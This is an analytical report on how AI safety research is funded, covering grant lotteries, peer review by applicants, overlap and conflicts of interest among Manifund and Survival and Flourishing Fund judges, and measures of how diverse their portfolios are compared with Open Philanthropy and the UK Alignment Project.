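Lotteries may change who receives grants. The British Academy reported greater diversity among the people and institutions it funded in the first year of its lottery trial, according to the title of a 2023 announcement listed in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). This is the funder's own early assessment. A German programme drew lots before peer review, so reviewers had fewer proposals to read. A study listed in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) associated this approach with a larger share of women and a lower estimated cost. Greater diversity and lower costs could be valuable even if the winners proposed entirely conventional research.

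In theory, lotteries should also save applicants' time. According to *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018), applicants in an ordinary contest put more work into their proposals as grants become scarcer, and much of that work has no scientific value. In a partial lottery, they only have to earn a place in the draw, so they gain nothing by polishing their proposals further. However, the model also predicts that the average project funded by a partial lottery is less valuable.

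Applicants have not reported that lotteries save them much time. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots for its Explorer Grants after reviewers have screened the proposals. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of applicants in which 69% said the lottery had not changed how they approached their application, and 75% said it had not changed how long they spent on it. They still had to pass the screen, and many may not have known how good a proposal needed to be. Shortening the application form might save more time.

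A Dutch experiment suggests that shorter applications need not change the rankings much. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes the experiment, which took place in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on the rankings. This suggests that panellists relied mostly on the CV and summary, which is efficient if those are good guides but disadvantages an unknown researcher with a good plan.

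Opinions on fairness vary with the programme and with whether the applicant won. New Zealand's applicants favoured random selection by about two to one. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a partial lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, and 81% of the winners whom Vingre and colleagues surveyed found this acceptable, compared with 57% of unsuccessful applicants. About half of each group thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. The Volkswagen Foundation found similarly mixed views of the lottery in its Experiment! programme, which applicants associated with equal opportunity but also with worries about quality and prestige. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* reports that Experiment! received more than 5,000 applications and made 183 grants. Fewer than 4% of applications succeeded, so reviewers had to make many fine distinctions, which makes a draw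 easier to defend.

### Do lotteries produce more novel research?

The 1000 Ideas programme provides the most detailed evidence. It gives small grants for bold, early-stage research, typically €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Board members screen anonymous applications for plausibility, then an international jury chooses some winners outright and enters other applications in a draw. FWF commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the programme, and Vingre and colleagues combined surveys and interviews with data on applicants' publications.

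They report that the lottery changed what the programme funded. When the jury decided, applicants with more novel publications were equally or less likely to win than others. Among applicants in the draw, those whose earlier work was more interdisciplinary or disruptive were more likely to win. In Vingre's article *Funding high-risk research*, the lead evaluator presents this as evidence that the lottery helps a portfolio include more unconventional ideas.

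A fair draw, however, gives novel proposals the same chance as any others. If applicants with novel proposals won the draw more often, either they were lucky or the statistical result reflected some other factor. A draw can remove a jury's bias against novelty only among the proposals that reach the draw, so it doesn't help novel proposals that reviewers have already screened out.

The applicants' own descriptions of their projects also gave no sign that the jury avoided risky ones. Among those who won outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, with a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who went into the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, since they contained only 30 and 39 people.

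Vingre and colleagues also compared the spread of citations. High-risk funding should widen this spread by producing more failures and more great successes. Among funded researchers, the adjusted standard deviation of citation impact was 3.01 in 1000 Ideas and 2.45 in FWF's ordinary project grants. Among unsuccessful applicants, the gap was nearly the same, at 2.97 and 2.52. The evaluators attribute the wider spread among funded researchers to the programme because the difference between the unsuccessful groups was not significant. A simpler explanation for the similar gaps is that 1000 Ideas attracts people whose work already varies more.

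The programme probably funds unusual work. Successful applicants' research became more novel after the award compared with that of unsuccessful applicants, and most grantees said they could not have pursued the idea otherwise. The money, the anonymity or the open tolerance of failure could explain this as well as the lottery could. The projects may also be less risky than the programme's name suggests. Only about a fifth of grantees told the evaluators that their original approach had failed, whereas Karnofsky was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure.

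Tolerating failure has some independent support. Wang judges that the clearest evidence that a funding rule produced more exceptional research comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period and did not change how reviewers scored proposals. This complicates the case for stopping failing work quickly. The best policy may be to let researchers abandon a failed idea while continuing to fund them, which is difficult for a funder who judges projects one grant at a time.

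### When applicants review one another

In distributed peer review, applicants score one another's proposals, replacing the review panel. Observatories have used it to allocate telescope time, and UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, and the Volkswagen Foundation have run trials of it for grants. It is practical because the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If a round has 200 applicants and each reads eight proposals, every proposal gets eight readings without a recruited panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's overloaded recommenders might welcome that.

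Adding more readers may not increase exploration. If the funder averages their scores, a proposal with one passionate supporter is no better off than before. Boudreau and colleagues' competition was similar, except that its evaluators were not applicants. About 14 people scored each proposal independently and the average decided the winners, yet very novel proposals still did badly.

Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that private interests explained their evaluators' scores, but those evaluators were not competing for the prizes. The problem could be worse in a small field like AI safety, where applicants can often recognise one another's work even when names are removed. A funder could give each applicant a small budget to spend on other people's proposals instead of averaging their scores. That would be closer to regranting and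 let one reader back an unusual idea, but it would make trading favours more profitable.

### What carries over to AI safety

The findings about how individuals judge projects seem most likely to apply to AI safety. Specialists in AI safety can also see more flaws in work close to their own, and anyone dividing a fixed budget may favour the project without an obvious weakness. Adding more judges doesn't change these habits, so a funder who wants exploration should choose some judges for their willingness to take risks and check whether they actually take them.

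Many AI safety grantmakers know more about their applicants than academic reviewers do. In the best experiments, reviewers read anonymous proposals from strangers, which is closest to how evaluators on Lightcone Commons might handle an unfamiliar applicant. Manifund instead asks regrantors to fund people they know. The poor record of lone supporters in Wang's data is therefore weak evidence against trusting a mentor who has watched a student work for six months, but stronger evidence against trusting a committee member who likes a stranger's proposal that everyone else dislikes. Wang's papers do at least come from machine learning, the parent field of much technical safety research.

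Measures based on publications transfer badly to AI safety. In medicine, librarians have indexed papers by subject for decades, so researchers can check whether anyone has combined two subjects before. AI safety has no comparable index, and some of its work appears in blog posts, software or advice to governments. Citations are also a poor measure of success for a contrarian grant, because few people work on a neglected agenda and would cite the results.

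Sample size is a harder obstacle. Wang found a gap of nearly eight points between the average-score rule and the lone-supporter rule when each chose about 700 papers, but he could not reliably distinguish them when each chose only about 70. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round listed 88 projects. A single round of that size could not show which rule picks better projects unless the difference were very large, so funders would have to pool results over several years.

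A partial lottery could help with that. Suppose a fund's managers have money for 20 of the 40 proposals near their cut-off and cannot tell which are better. If they draw the winners at random, the funded and unfunded groups will differ only by chance, and the managers can later compare how the two groups did. The managers lose little, since they had no confidence in their ranking of those proposals.

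## How independent are the judges from one another?

Thirteen regrantors give an odd project a 75% chance of finding a backer only if each decides independently. But AI safety grantmakers often know one another, have worked in the same places and discuss the same applicants.

The chance that at least one judge funds an odd project depends on how independent the judges are. Suppose each of the 13 judges would fund such a project 10% of the time. If all 13 share one opinion of it with probability c, and otherwise judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 0.1c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.9¹³).

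| c | Chance of finding a backer | Independent judges needed for the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 13 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 26% | 3 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two judges' decisions. When c is 0.5, recruiting more judges of the same kind helps little. Doubling the panel from 13 to 26 judges raises the chance from 42% to 52%, and no number of judges can raise it above 55%. Halving c to 0.25 and keeping 13 judges raises the chance to 58%.

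Agreement among judges can be a good sign, since competent judges should agree about an obviously good project. It does harm when they agree because they have all missed the same thing.

### How often regrantors back the same project

Manifund's public records give a rough measure of how independent its regrantors are from one another. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors funded 88 projects, and at least two regrantors funded 25 of them (28%). Those 25 projects received $1.28 million of the $1.98 million granted, or 65%. Forethought alone received $365,000 from five regrantors.

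The 65% figure overstates the overlap. For example, a film about humanity gradually losing power to AI counts as a shared project because Chen added $3,000 to Gavin Leech's $97,000. Excluding the money from each project's largest backer reduces the overlap to about $480,000, or 24%. Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure (which Habryka heads) account for about half of that.

Much of the overlap also comes from Kidd and Chen, who make many small grants. At least one of them helped fund 23 of the 25 shared projects. The other regrantors funded 50 projects, only ten of which were backed by more than one of them. Ethan Perez, Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla gave away a total of $310,000, and every project they funded also had money from another regrantor.

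Even independent regrantors would sometimes choose the same project. If 13 regrantors each funded one proposal in 20 at random, 28% of the funded projects would have two or more backers, which is also the actual share. If each funded one in 100, only 6% would. Manifund's dashboard lists grants but not refusals, so someone would have to count the proposals that regrantors passed over to learn which rate is closer to the real one.

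### Shared evidence, deference or splitting the bill

The regrantors' written comments suggest several reasons for the overlap. Forethought's backers seem to have known its work already. Perez wrote that the work had introduced him and his collaborators to new areas of research, while Bates admired Forethought's strategy work and thought the organization was short of money. Perez and Bates gave separate reasons, but people who read the same research can share its blind spots.

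Other comments describe relying on colleagues. Thomas Larsen supported a project on acausal interactions, which are deals or conflicts between agents that can predict one another without communicating. He had asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only good things. Becker was the only regrantor behind $150,000 for the research group Lyptus, but he described his assessment as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Counting a project's backers does not reveal this kind of deference.

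Some regrantors appear to have agreed to share the funding of a project. Four gave $10,000 each to the research group Transluce in March 2026, and three gave $5,000 each to the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* in May 2025. Equal amounts in the same month suggest an arrangement, although regrantors also tend to choose round numbers. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from mid-2023, describes a clearer case, in which many regrantors were independently excited about Apollo Research and three of them coordinated a $310,000 grant. Manifund also noticed some "funding chicken" when several regrantors might support the same project, presumably because each hoped that another would pay.

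Overall, the comments suggest that judges relied on the same evidence more than they copied one another, but people explaining a grant in public have little reason to admit copying. Well-known organisations can also draw money away from a regrantor's speciality. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone Infrastructure $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, although he had meant to fund individuals studying deceptive behaviour in AI.

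### Four backers for one researcher

Private knowledge and deference both influenced the first grant to what became Timaeus. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues asked for money to test developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They had no other funding, though they had sent similar requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, says that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so had information that other donors lacked. Richardson, who works for Manifund, considers this the ideal use of regranting.

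Manifund wrote in 2026 that Weinberg and Kidd followed Hubinger's endorsement. But in 2023 it wrote that Weinberg was already excited about the project and offered to match other donations at 10%, and that Hubinger took up her offer. Both accounts can be true if Weinberg made her offer first and paid after Hubinger did. The payment history on the profile page of Hoogland (2026) fits this order, since it shows $100,000 followed by several smaller sums. A fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also contributed.

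Those four people's opinions were not all independent. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, which Kidd helped to run, and Weinberg offered her money to match other people's. However, Richardson notes that two other respected researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had endorsed the agenda.

A later funder who counts how many judges have approved a proposal can easily become overconfident. Suppose again that one proposal in ten is good, and that each judge approves 60% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. One approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 10% to 25%. Four independent approvals raise it to 90%, but if three of the four judges followed the first, the chance is still 25%. Hoogland agrees with Manifund that its public support helped his team win later grants, although Richardson thinks the team would probably have found the money anyway.

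Hoogland has since started to influence grants himself. In 2026, he recommended a former employee's project to JueYan Zhang, who funded it. Hoogland disclosed the connection and listed his reservations about the project. Manifund would also like to recruit him as a regrantor. Each step is reasonable, but together they show how one mentor's contacts can shape who judges the next applicants.

### The same people on several panels

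Some people have judged grants or run the process for several funds, so the number of funds overstates the number of separate opinions.

| Person | Grantmaking roles | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund, ARM Fund, Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons | Head of Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Caleb Parikh | Long-Term Future Fund, ARM Fund, Lightcone Commons | Adviser to the Transformative AI Fund |
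| Zvi Mowshowitz | Survival and Flourishing Fund (four rounds), Lightcone Commons | Writer |
| Nate Soares | Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025), Lightcone Commons | President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| JueYan Zhang | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund speculation grants | |

Parikh, for example, led both the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund and was also one of the platform's evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* tentatively listed each fund as contributing about $2 million. The two funds had other managers, but a donor would have been mistaken to count them as unrelated sources of judgment.

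Shared employers connect other judges. Of the eight evaluators Habryka named when he launched the platform, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Manifund (2026) listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, six of whom worked at Anthropic. Manifund admits that the list's section for people with "interesting networks" in other fields, countries or age groups needs more names. That section's only entry is a student working at Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Weinberg also works.

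The programmes share fewer judges than the table might suggest. Of the eight evaluators, only Habryka is also on Manifund's list, partly because Manifund prefers people who cannot already make grants elsewhere.

Judges can also influence one another without sitting on the same panel. In 2023, Manifund shared knowledge and plans with the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed, Open Philanthropy and another funder in a Slack channel. This helps funders avoid paying for the same thing twice, but one funder's opinion of an applicant may reach the others before they evaluate the applicant themselves.

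### What networks know, and whom they miss

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for having more judges because contacts, location and expertise limit what any grantmaker can see, so many people will each notice a few good opportunities. Lightspeed Grants chose its five or so evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and people who could vouch for them, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

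A contact's private knowledge is especially useful because, as Habryka points out, applicants have an incentive to sell themselves aggressively. Without it, a funder has to rely more on credentials, which also favours insiders.

More regrantors will not widen the search much if they all know the same researchers. Weinberg acknowledged that people without good connections in the San Francisco Bay Area find it much harder to get funding. She was disappointed that Manifund had few regrantors even in Britain, and attributed this largely to Manifund being based in San Francisco. A critic complained that over 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund, which did not seem to need regrantors to discover them.

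Even when anyone can apply, applicants still need contacts if an insider has to endorse their application. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a speculation grantor usually has to do this. Recommenders there can make exceptions, but Habryka wrote in the comments on *Lightcone Commons* that he would not feel comfortable telling applicants that the speculation grant was optional in any meaningful way.

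None of these programmes appears to publish success rates for applicants with and without a connection to a judge. A list of grants to acquaintances looks the same whether the judges have good private information or are favouring their friends. Comparing the results of grantees who knew a judge with those of grantees who didn't would help distinguish the two. If the strangers did better on average, the judges were probably holding strangers to a higher standard.

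### Conflicts of interest

The connections that give judges private information also give them reasons to be biased. When Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000, she disclosed that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Her colleague Larsen also gave Lightcone money and disclosed a conflict of interest. In the same cycle, three other regrantors gave $15,000 to the *AI 2027* team, which is part of the AI Futures Project. These grants may all have been good, but they show how small the group of judges and grantees is.

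Habryka's position raises a similar problem on a larger scale. He runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates applications for it. Tallinn is one of its largest funders, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1.3 million of Tallinn's money for Lightcone Infrastructure. Soares sat on the fund's Main Track in the same round. His institute's grant came almost entirely from the Freedom Track, so he probably directed little money to it. However, recommenders discussed applications with one another, and another recommender may find it awkward to criticise an organisation whose president is on the panel.

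One commenter worried about friendships when the Long-Term Future Fund sent money to Lightcone Commons, but thought such conflicts were inevitable in a small field and acceptable if people recognised them. Disclosure helps donors, but they still have to guess how much a relationship affected the decision. Mowshowitz worries that controlling money could itself make evaluators think less clearly, though he says this has not happened to him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

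A ban on funding former students or colleagues would prevent the most obvious favouritism, but it would also have blocked Hubinger's grant to Hoogland. Hoogland's recommendation to Zhang suggests a compromise. Hoogland, who had private knowledge of the project, wrote down its strengths and weaknesses and disclosed the relationship, and someone else decided whether to fund it.

### Keeping opinions apart

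The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses separate tracks to try to bring in different opinions. In its 2025 round, which had about 120 proposals, the Main Track funded 60 of the listed projects, the Freedom Track 71 and the Fairness Track 21. Even if the tracks had chosen independently, they would have agreed on some projects by chance.

| Tracks | Projects both funded | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
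| Main and Freedom | 46 | 36 |
| Main and Fairness | 12 | 11 |
| Freedom and Fairness | 15 | 12 |

The Main and Freedom tracks agreed clearly more often than chance, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, while the Fairness Track's choices were nearly unrelated to the Main Track's. Correlation is a crude measure here because it treats a $5,000 contribution like a $1 million one. It also misses some agreement, because a grant from one track makes further money for the same recipient less valuable to the other tracks. Still, the three Fairness recommenders seem to have judged the most independently, although they directed the least money.

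Funders can also recruit outsiders, though these recruits may soon become insiders. Manifund has given budgets to some people who were less connected but seemed promising. It cites Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023, as one who went on to work in AI safety. He joined METR in 2025 and now works at Anthropic. His career suggests that Manifund is good at spotting talent, but a programme that wants independent judges will have to keep finding new ones.

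Judges could also form their opinions before seeing anyone else's. But *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender whom a colleague calls Zach, reports that recommenders in the 2026 round could read one another's notes and ask questions. One experienced recommender drew curves that gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, then changed them after Zach disagreed. Zach believed the original curves did not reflect the recommender's real views, so the conversation may have corrected a mistake. A recommender who thought they might be the one described replied that the curves made more sense in context.

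AI summaries are a newer source of correlation between judges. In the same critique, Zach, who did not read any application in full, says that recommenders often used these summaries instead. If a summary leaves out the best part of an unusual proposal, everyone who relies on it will miss that part, even if they never speak to one another.

Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to show their evaluations to all the funders and other evaluators, partly so that colleagues can challenge them. Evaluators can restrict who sees their work, but this option is mainly for sensitive information. The platform could get much of the benefit of both independent judgment and debate by hiding evaluations until everyone has submitted a first ranking, then opening them for discussion. Comparing the rankings before and after the discussion would show how much the evaluators had influenced one another.

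Sharing applications is less likely to correlate judges' decisions than sharing opinions is. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the database grantmaking.ai, so a new set of judges could consider a stranger who had applied to one of them.

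## Are the resulting portfolios more diverse than those of large funders?

Public records suggest that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spread its technical research money more widely in 2025 than Open Philanthropy did in 2024, and gave an unusually large share of it to theory. Manifund's regrantors funded many small and odd projects, but most of their money went to a few larger ones. Independent judges could still choose the same work as a foundation, and a funder does not need many of them to get variety. A British government programme with an ordinary review panel also funded a wide range of research.

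### A list of agendas and a way to count them

Measuring diversity requires a list of agendas. The fullest is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 links into more than 70 agendas in seven groups. The work in an agenda can share a method, an aim or only the people who do it. The review leaves out policy, strategy and misuse, which many grants fund.

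The list is useful but rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader from the company AE Studio said that the three titles listed as its work did not exist, though the links were correct. Arb also has ties to both sides of this comparison. Coefficient Giving paid for the review, and Gavin Leech, who works on the series, is a Manifund regrantor.

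Given a list of agendas, the simplest measure of diversity is the number that receive any money. This count treats an agenda that receives $1,000 the same as one that receives $1 million. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, accounts for the amounts by adding up the squares of each agenda's share of the money. If a funder gives 50%, 30% and 20% of its money to three agendas, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of agendas, here about 2.6, which means the money is as concentrated as if the funder had split it equally among 2.6 agendas.

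The effective number ignores how similar the agendas are. Suppose one funder splits its money equally between two ways of studying a model's internal workings, while another splits it between one of those and pure mathematics. Both have an effective number of 2. The Rao-Stirling index separates them by multiplying the shares of each pair of agendas by the distance between them, then adding up the results:

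D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, for all i ≠ j

Here pᵢ is the share of agenda i, and dᵢⱼ is a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). If the two similar agendas are 0.2 apart, the first funder scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the second funder's agendas are 0.9 apart, it scores 0.45.

Someone has to choose the distances between agendas, and one option is to compare the problems they try to solve. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) records these problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the difficulty of building systems that accept correction. If two agendas address three problems between them and have one in common, their distance could be two-thirds, the fraction of the problems that only one of them addresses.

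### Three specialists or three generalists

A field can be diverse even if none of its funders is. Suppose three funders have equal budgets and there are three agendas.

| Funders | Effective number for each funder | Effective number for all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Each backs a different agenda | 1 | 3 |
| Each splits its money 50/30/20 in the same way | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Funders who each specialize in a different subject can together cover the field evenly, whereas adding more generalists with the same broad portfolio only increases the amount of money. A regrantor who funds a single neglected subject can therefore do more for the field's diversity than one who copies a foundation's balanced portfolio on a smaller scale.

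The effective number also depends on budget sizes. If one specialist has 90% of the money and the other two have 5% each, the effective number for all three falls from 3 to about 1.2. In a field where one foundation supplies most of the money, small funders can barely change this figure. They can still sustain an agenda that would otherwise have no funding, but only the plain count of agendas reflects this.

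### What regrantors and recommenders paid for

Both programmes gave much of their money to work other than technical research. The table sorts the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle and the 88 entries in SFF's 2025 round, based on project titles and each recipient's main activity. Field-building includes training, travel, career grants and shared infrastructure. The last row covers biosecurity, forecasting, animal welfare and projects with an unclear purpose.

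| Type of work | Manifund, dollars | Manifund, grants | SFF, dollars | SFF, grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | 35% | 39% | 20% | 25% |
| Strategy, policy and governance | 20% | 7% | 45% | 34% |
| Media and public communication | 17% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| Field-building | 21% | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| Other or unclear | 6% | 16% | 18% | 24% |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, AI Digest's interactive demonstrations of what AI can do count here as media. Counting them as technical evaluations would raise the technical share of Manifund's money from 35% to 40%.

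The eight largest recipients on Manifund's dashboard received 56% of the money. Only two of them, the research group Lyptus and the project on acausal interactions, mainly do technical research. The others are Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure, the training organisation Apart, a feature film, AI Digest and a blogging fellowship. Regrantors also fund projects that few foundations would pay for, such as a musical about AI safety ($10,000) and a pilot experiment on needing less sleep (about $1,200), but most of these grants are very small.

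SFF and Manifund each funded 88 projects. The effective number of projects, weighted by dollars, is about 43 for SFF but only 16 for Manifund. Without Forethought, which five regrantors backed, Manifund's figure would be about 25.

The two programmes also share recipients. At least seven of Manifund's projects belong to organisations on SFF's 2025 list, including Forethought, Lightcone and the journalism centre Tarbell. These projects received about 35% of Manifund's money. The other 65% went to projects that SFF's round did not list, a substantial difference given that both funders draw on the same community.

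SFF looks much less diverse when the categories are whole causes. The effective number of causes is about 1.3, based on the estimates in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which include $29.4 million for AI and $2.6 million for biosecurity. The analyst has the impression that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk, resilience to global catastrophes and research on which causes to prioritise. SFF's separate theme rounds for 2026 may reverse some of this narrowing.

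### How the technical money divides

The next table covers only the technical research grants, about $700,000 from Manifund and $7.0 million from SFF, sorted into Arb's seven groups. The first column gives each group's share of the roughly 770 research outputs that the review lists under the seven groups, as a rough picture of what the field works on.

| Group | Field's outputs | Manifund, dollars | Manifund, grants | SFF, dollars | SFF, grants |
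|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling model behaviour | 29% | 23% | 33% | 28% | 32% |
| Interpretability (studying models' internal workings) | 26% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Evaluations | 24% | 44% | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Theory | 8% | 7% | 4% | 26% | 36% |
| Systems of many agents | 8% | 12% | 11% | 15% | 14% |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 3% | 8% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety by construction | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
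| Effective number of groups | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The first row is partly a catch-all because it includes organisations that work on several agendas, such as FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety. Lyptus's $150,000 counts as evaluations and makes up almost half of Manifund's money in that category.

Measured by effective number, SFF's technical portfolio is about as broad as the field's output, and Manifund's is somewhat narrower. Combining the two with equal weight gives an effective number of 4.3, slightly below SFF's alone, so Manifund adds no breadth across these broad groups. It may add some within them, where its small grants pay for projects that no larger funder has noticed.

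The comparison changes when the distance between agendas is taken into account. Four of the groups mostly run experiments on existing models: model behaviour, interpretability, evaluations and using AI to make AI safe. Suppose those four are 0.5 apart from one another and every other pair of groups is 1 apart. The Rao-Stirling index is then 0.68 for SFF, 0.55 for the field's outputs and 0.53 for Manifund. SFF scores clearly higher because it gives so much to theory and to systems of many agents, which are far from the field's usual work. Different distances would change the gap, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

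The low shares for interpretability may not be a mistake, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own interpretability teams, and a small fund adds more variety by paying for what those companies neglect. Part-time judges have also sometimes funded interpretability. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for late 2023 lists seven Lightspeed grants with interpretability in the title, worth $413,000 in total.

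### Open Philanthropy's narrow year

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) is the best outside count of grants by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. It is a few hours' work and categorizes the published grants mostly from their names. By this count, 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks.

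That 68% share alone limits the effective number to about 2.2 (1/0.68²), even if every other dollar had gone to a different agenda. Manifund and SFF had higher effective numbers, at 3.6 and 4.4. The categories differ, and the analyst counted technical field-building as well as research, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

One year of grants is weak evidence of what a foundation prefers to fund, though. Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Open Philanthropy's technical grants outside evaluations came to $62 million in 2022 and $43 million in 2023, and the analyst projected about $11 million for 2024. The total, about $116 million, is more than SFF and Lightspeed gave to all causes in those three years.

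A large funder can also concentrate most of its money on a few agendas and still give a minor one more than a small fund could. SFF's 2025 round gave about $1.8 million to theory. One per cent of the $351 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building that year would have been $3.5 million. Whether an agenda is neglected therefore depends on the dollars it receives as well as its share.

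The narrowness may reflect a shortage of grantmakers or of projects ready to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that the team had been short of grantmakers, partly because technical ones were hard to hire, which supports the case for using other people's judgment. But he also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Regrantors might find more because they know people who have not yet written a proposal, or because they have a lower bar.

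Coefficient's budget for this work has grown so much since 2024 that the old percentages may no longer describe it. They show how concentrated a single foundation's spending can become in one year, but they don't establish that it always ignores minority agendas.

### A review panel that funded 60 kinds of project

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is a useful comparison because it relies on expert review. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, fewer than one in 13 of the original applications.

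The winners' fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what happens if a system deliberately forgets things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that judges how reliable information is without pursuing goals of its own.

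The records of Manifund and SFF contain few such projects, and Silverstein and Ganguli's project does not obviously fit any category in Arb's taxonomy. The institute reached these people by inviting academics from many disciplines to apply, offering enough money to interest them and listing innovation among its criteria. A regrantor who funds friends and former students would probably never have met them.

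The institute chose these three examples to showcase, so the other 57 grants could be more conventional. Its announcement gives no amounts for individual projects, so the effective number can't be calculated. The announcement also omits how often reviewers rejected a proposal that one of them loved. But the round shows that a panel can produce variety when a wide range of people apply. Sah's concern that layers of approval discourage unfamiliar ideas applies less if the funder seeks out unfamiliar applicants.

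The project also has some ties to the other funders. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, JueYan Zhang's small pooled fund.

### Agendas that depend on the smaller funds

Agent foundations is the clearest case of an agenda that gets more support from many-judge funds than from large funders. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what agency, goals and optimisation are, in the hope of understanding systems far more capable than today's. In 2025, SFF gave $593,000 to Sam Eisenstat's research programme, $258,000 to John Wentworth and $202,000 to James Payor, and made several similar grants. In the 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's grants, the main areas outside evaluations include interpretability, robustness and value alignment, but not theory. Large funders may still support some theory, since the count's "other" category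 may include it and the Alignment Project's grants for mathematics and learning theory overlap with agent foundations.

The table for this SFF round shows that the simulated judge, whose curves average those of all the recommenders, put about 10% of its money into theory, compared with about 5% for the human recommenders. This suggests that a lone enthusiast was not behind the theory grants.

| Source of the recommendation | Given to theory | Share of its money |
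|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $703,000 | 5% |
| Freedom Track | $750,000 | 5% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% |
| Simulated average | $342,000 | 10% |

The same is true of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid causes of large-scale suffering, including conflict between advanced AI systems. It received $200,000, of which $117,000 came from the simulated average. This panel evidently liked agendas that are unusual in the field as a whole, and a committee of the same people might have funded them too.

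SFF's diversity therefore seems to come more from who is on the panel, and who chose them, than from letting one person act alone. Mowshowitz, one of the Freedom Track's recommenders, gives mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations their own section in his guide for donors. Tallinn also sets the priorities for applicants, as Shapira described. As in the worked example of the specialists, Tallinn's money widens the field because his views differ from those of Coefficient's staff, and it might do so even with a simpler process.

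Manifund's grants are better examples of individual discretion. Thomas Larsen alone gave $40,000 to a project called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, and Leech alone gave $10,000 to one on virtue ethics and how AI systems learn. The $80,000 for acausal research came from three regrantors, one of whom gave half. A foundation would have had little reason to set up a programme for any of these subjects.

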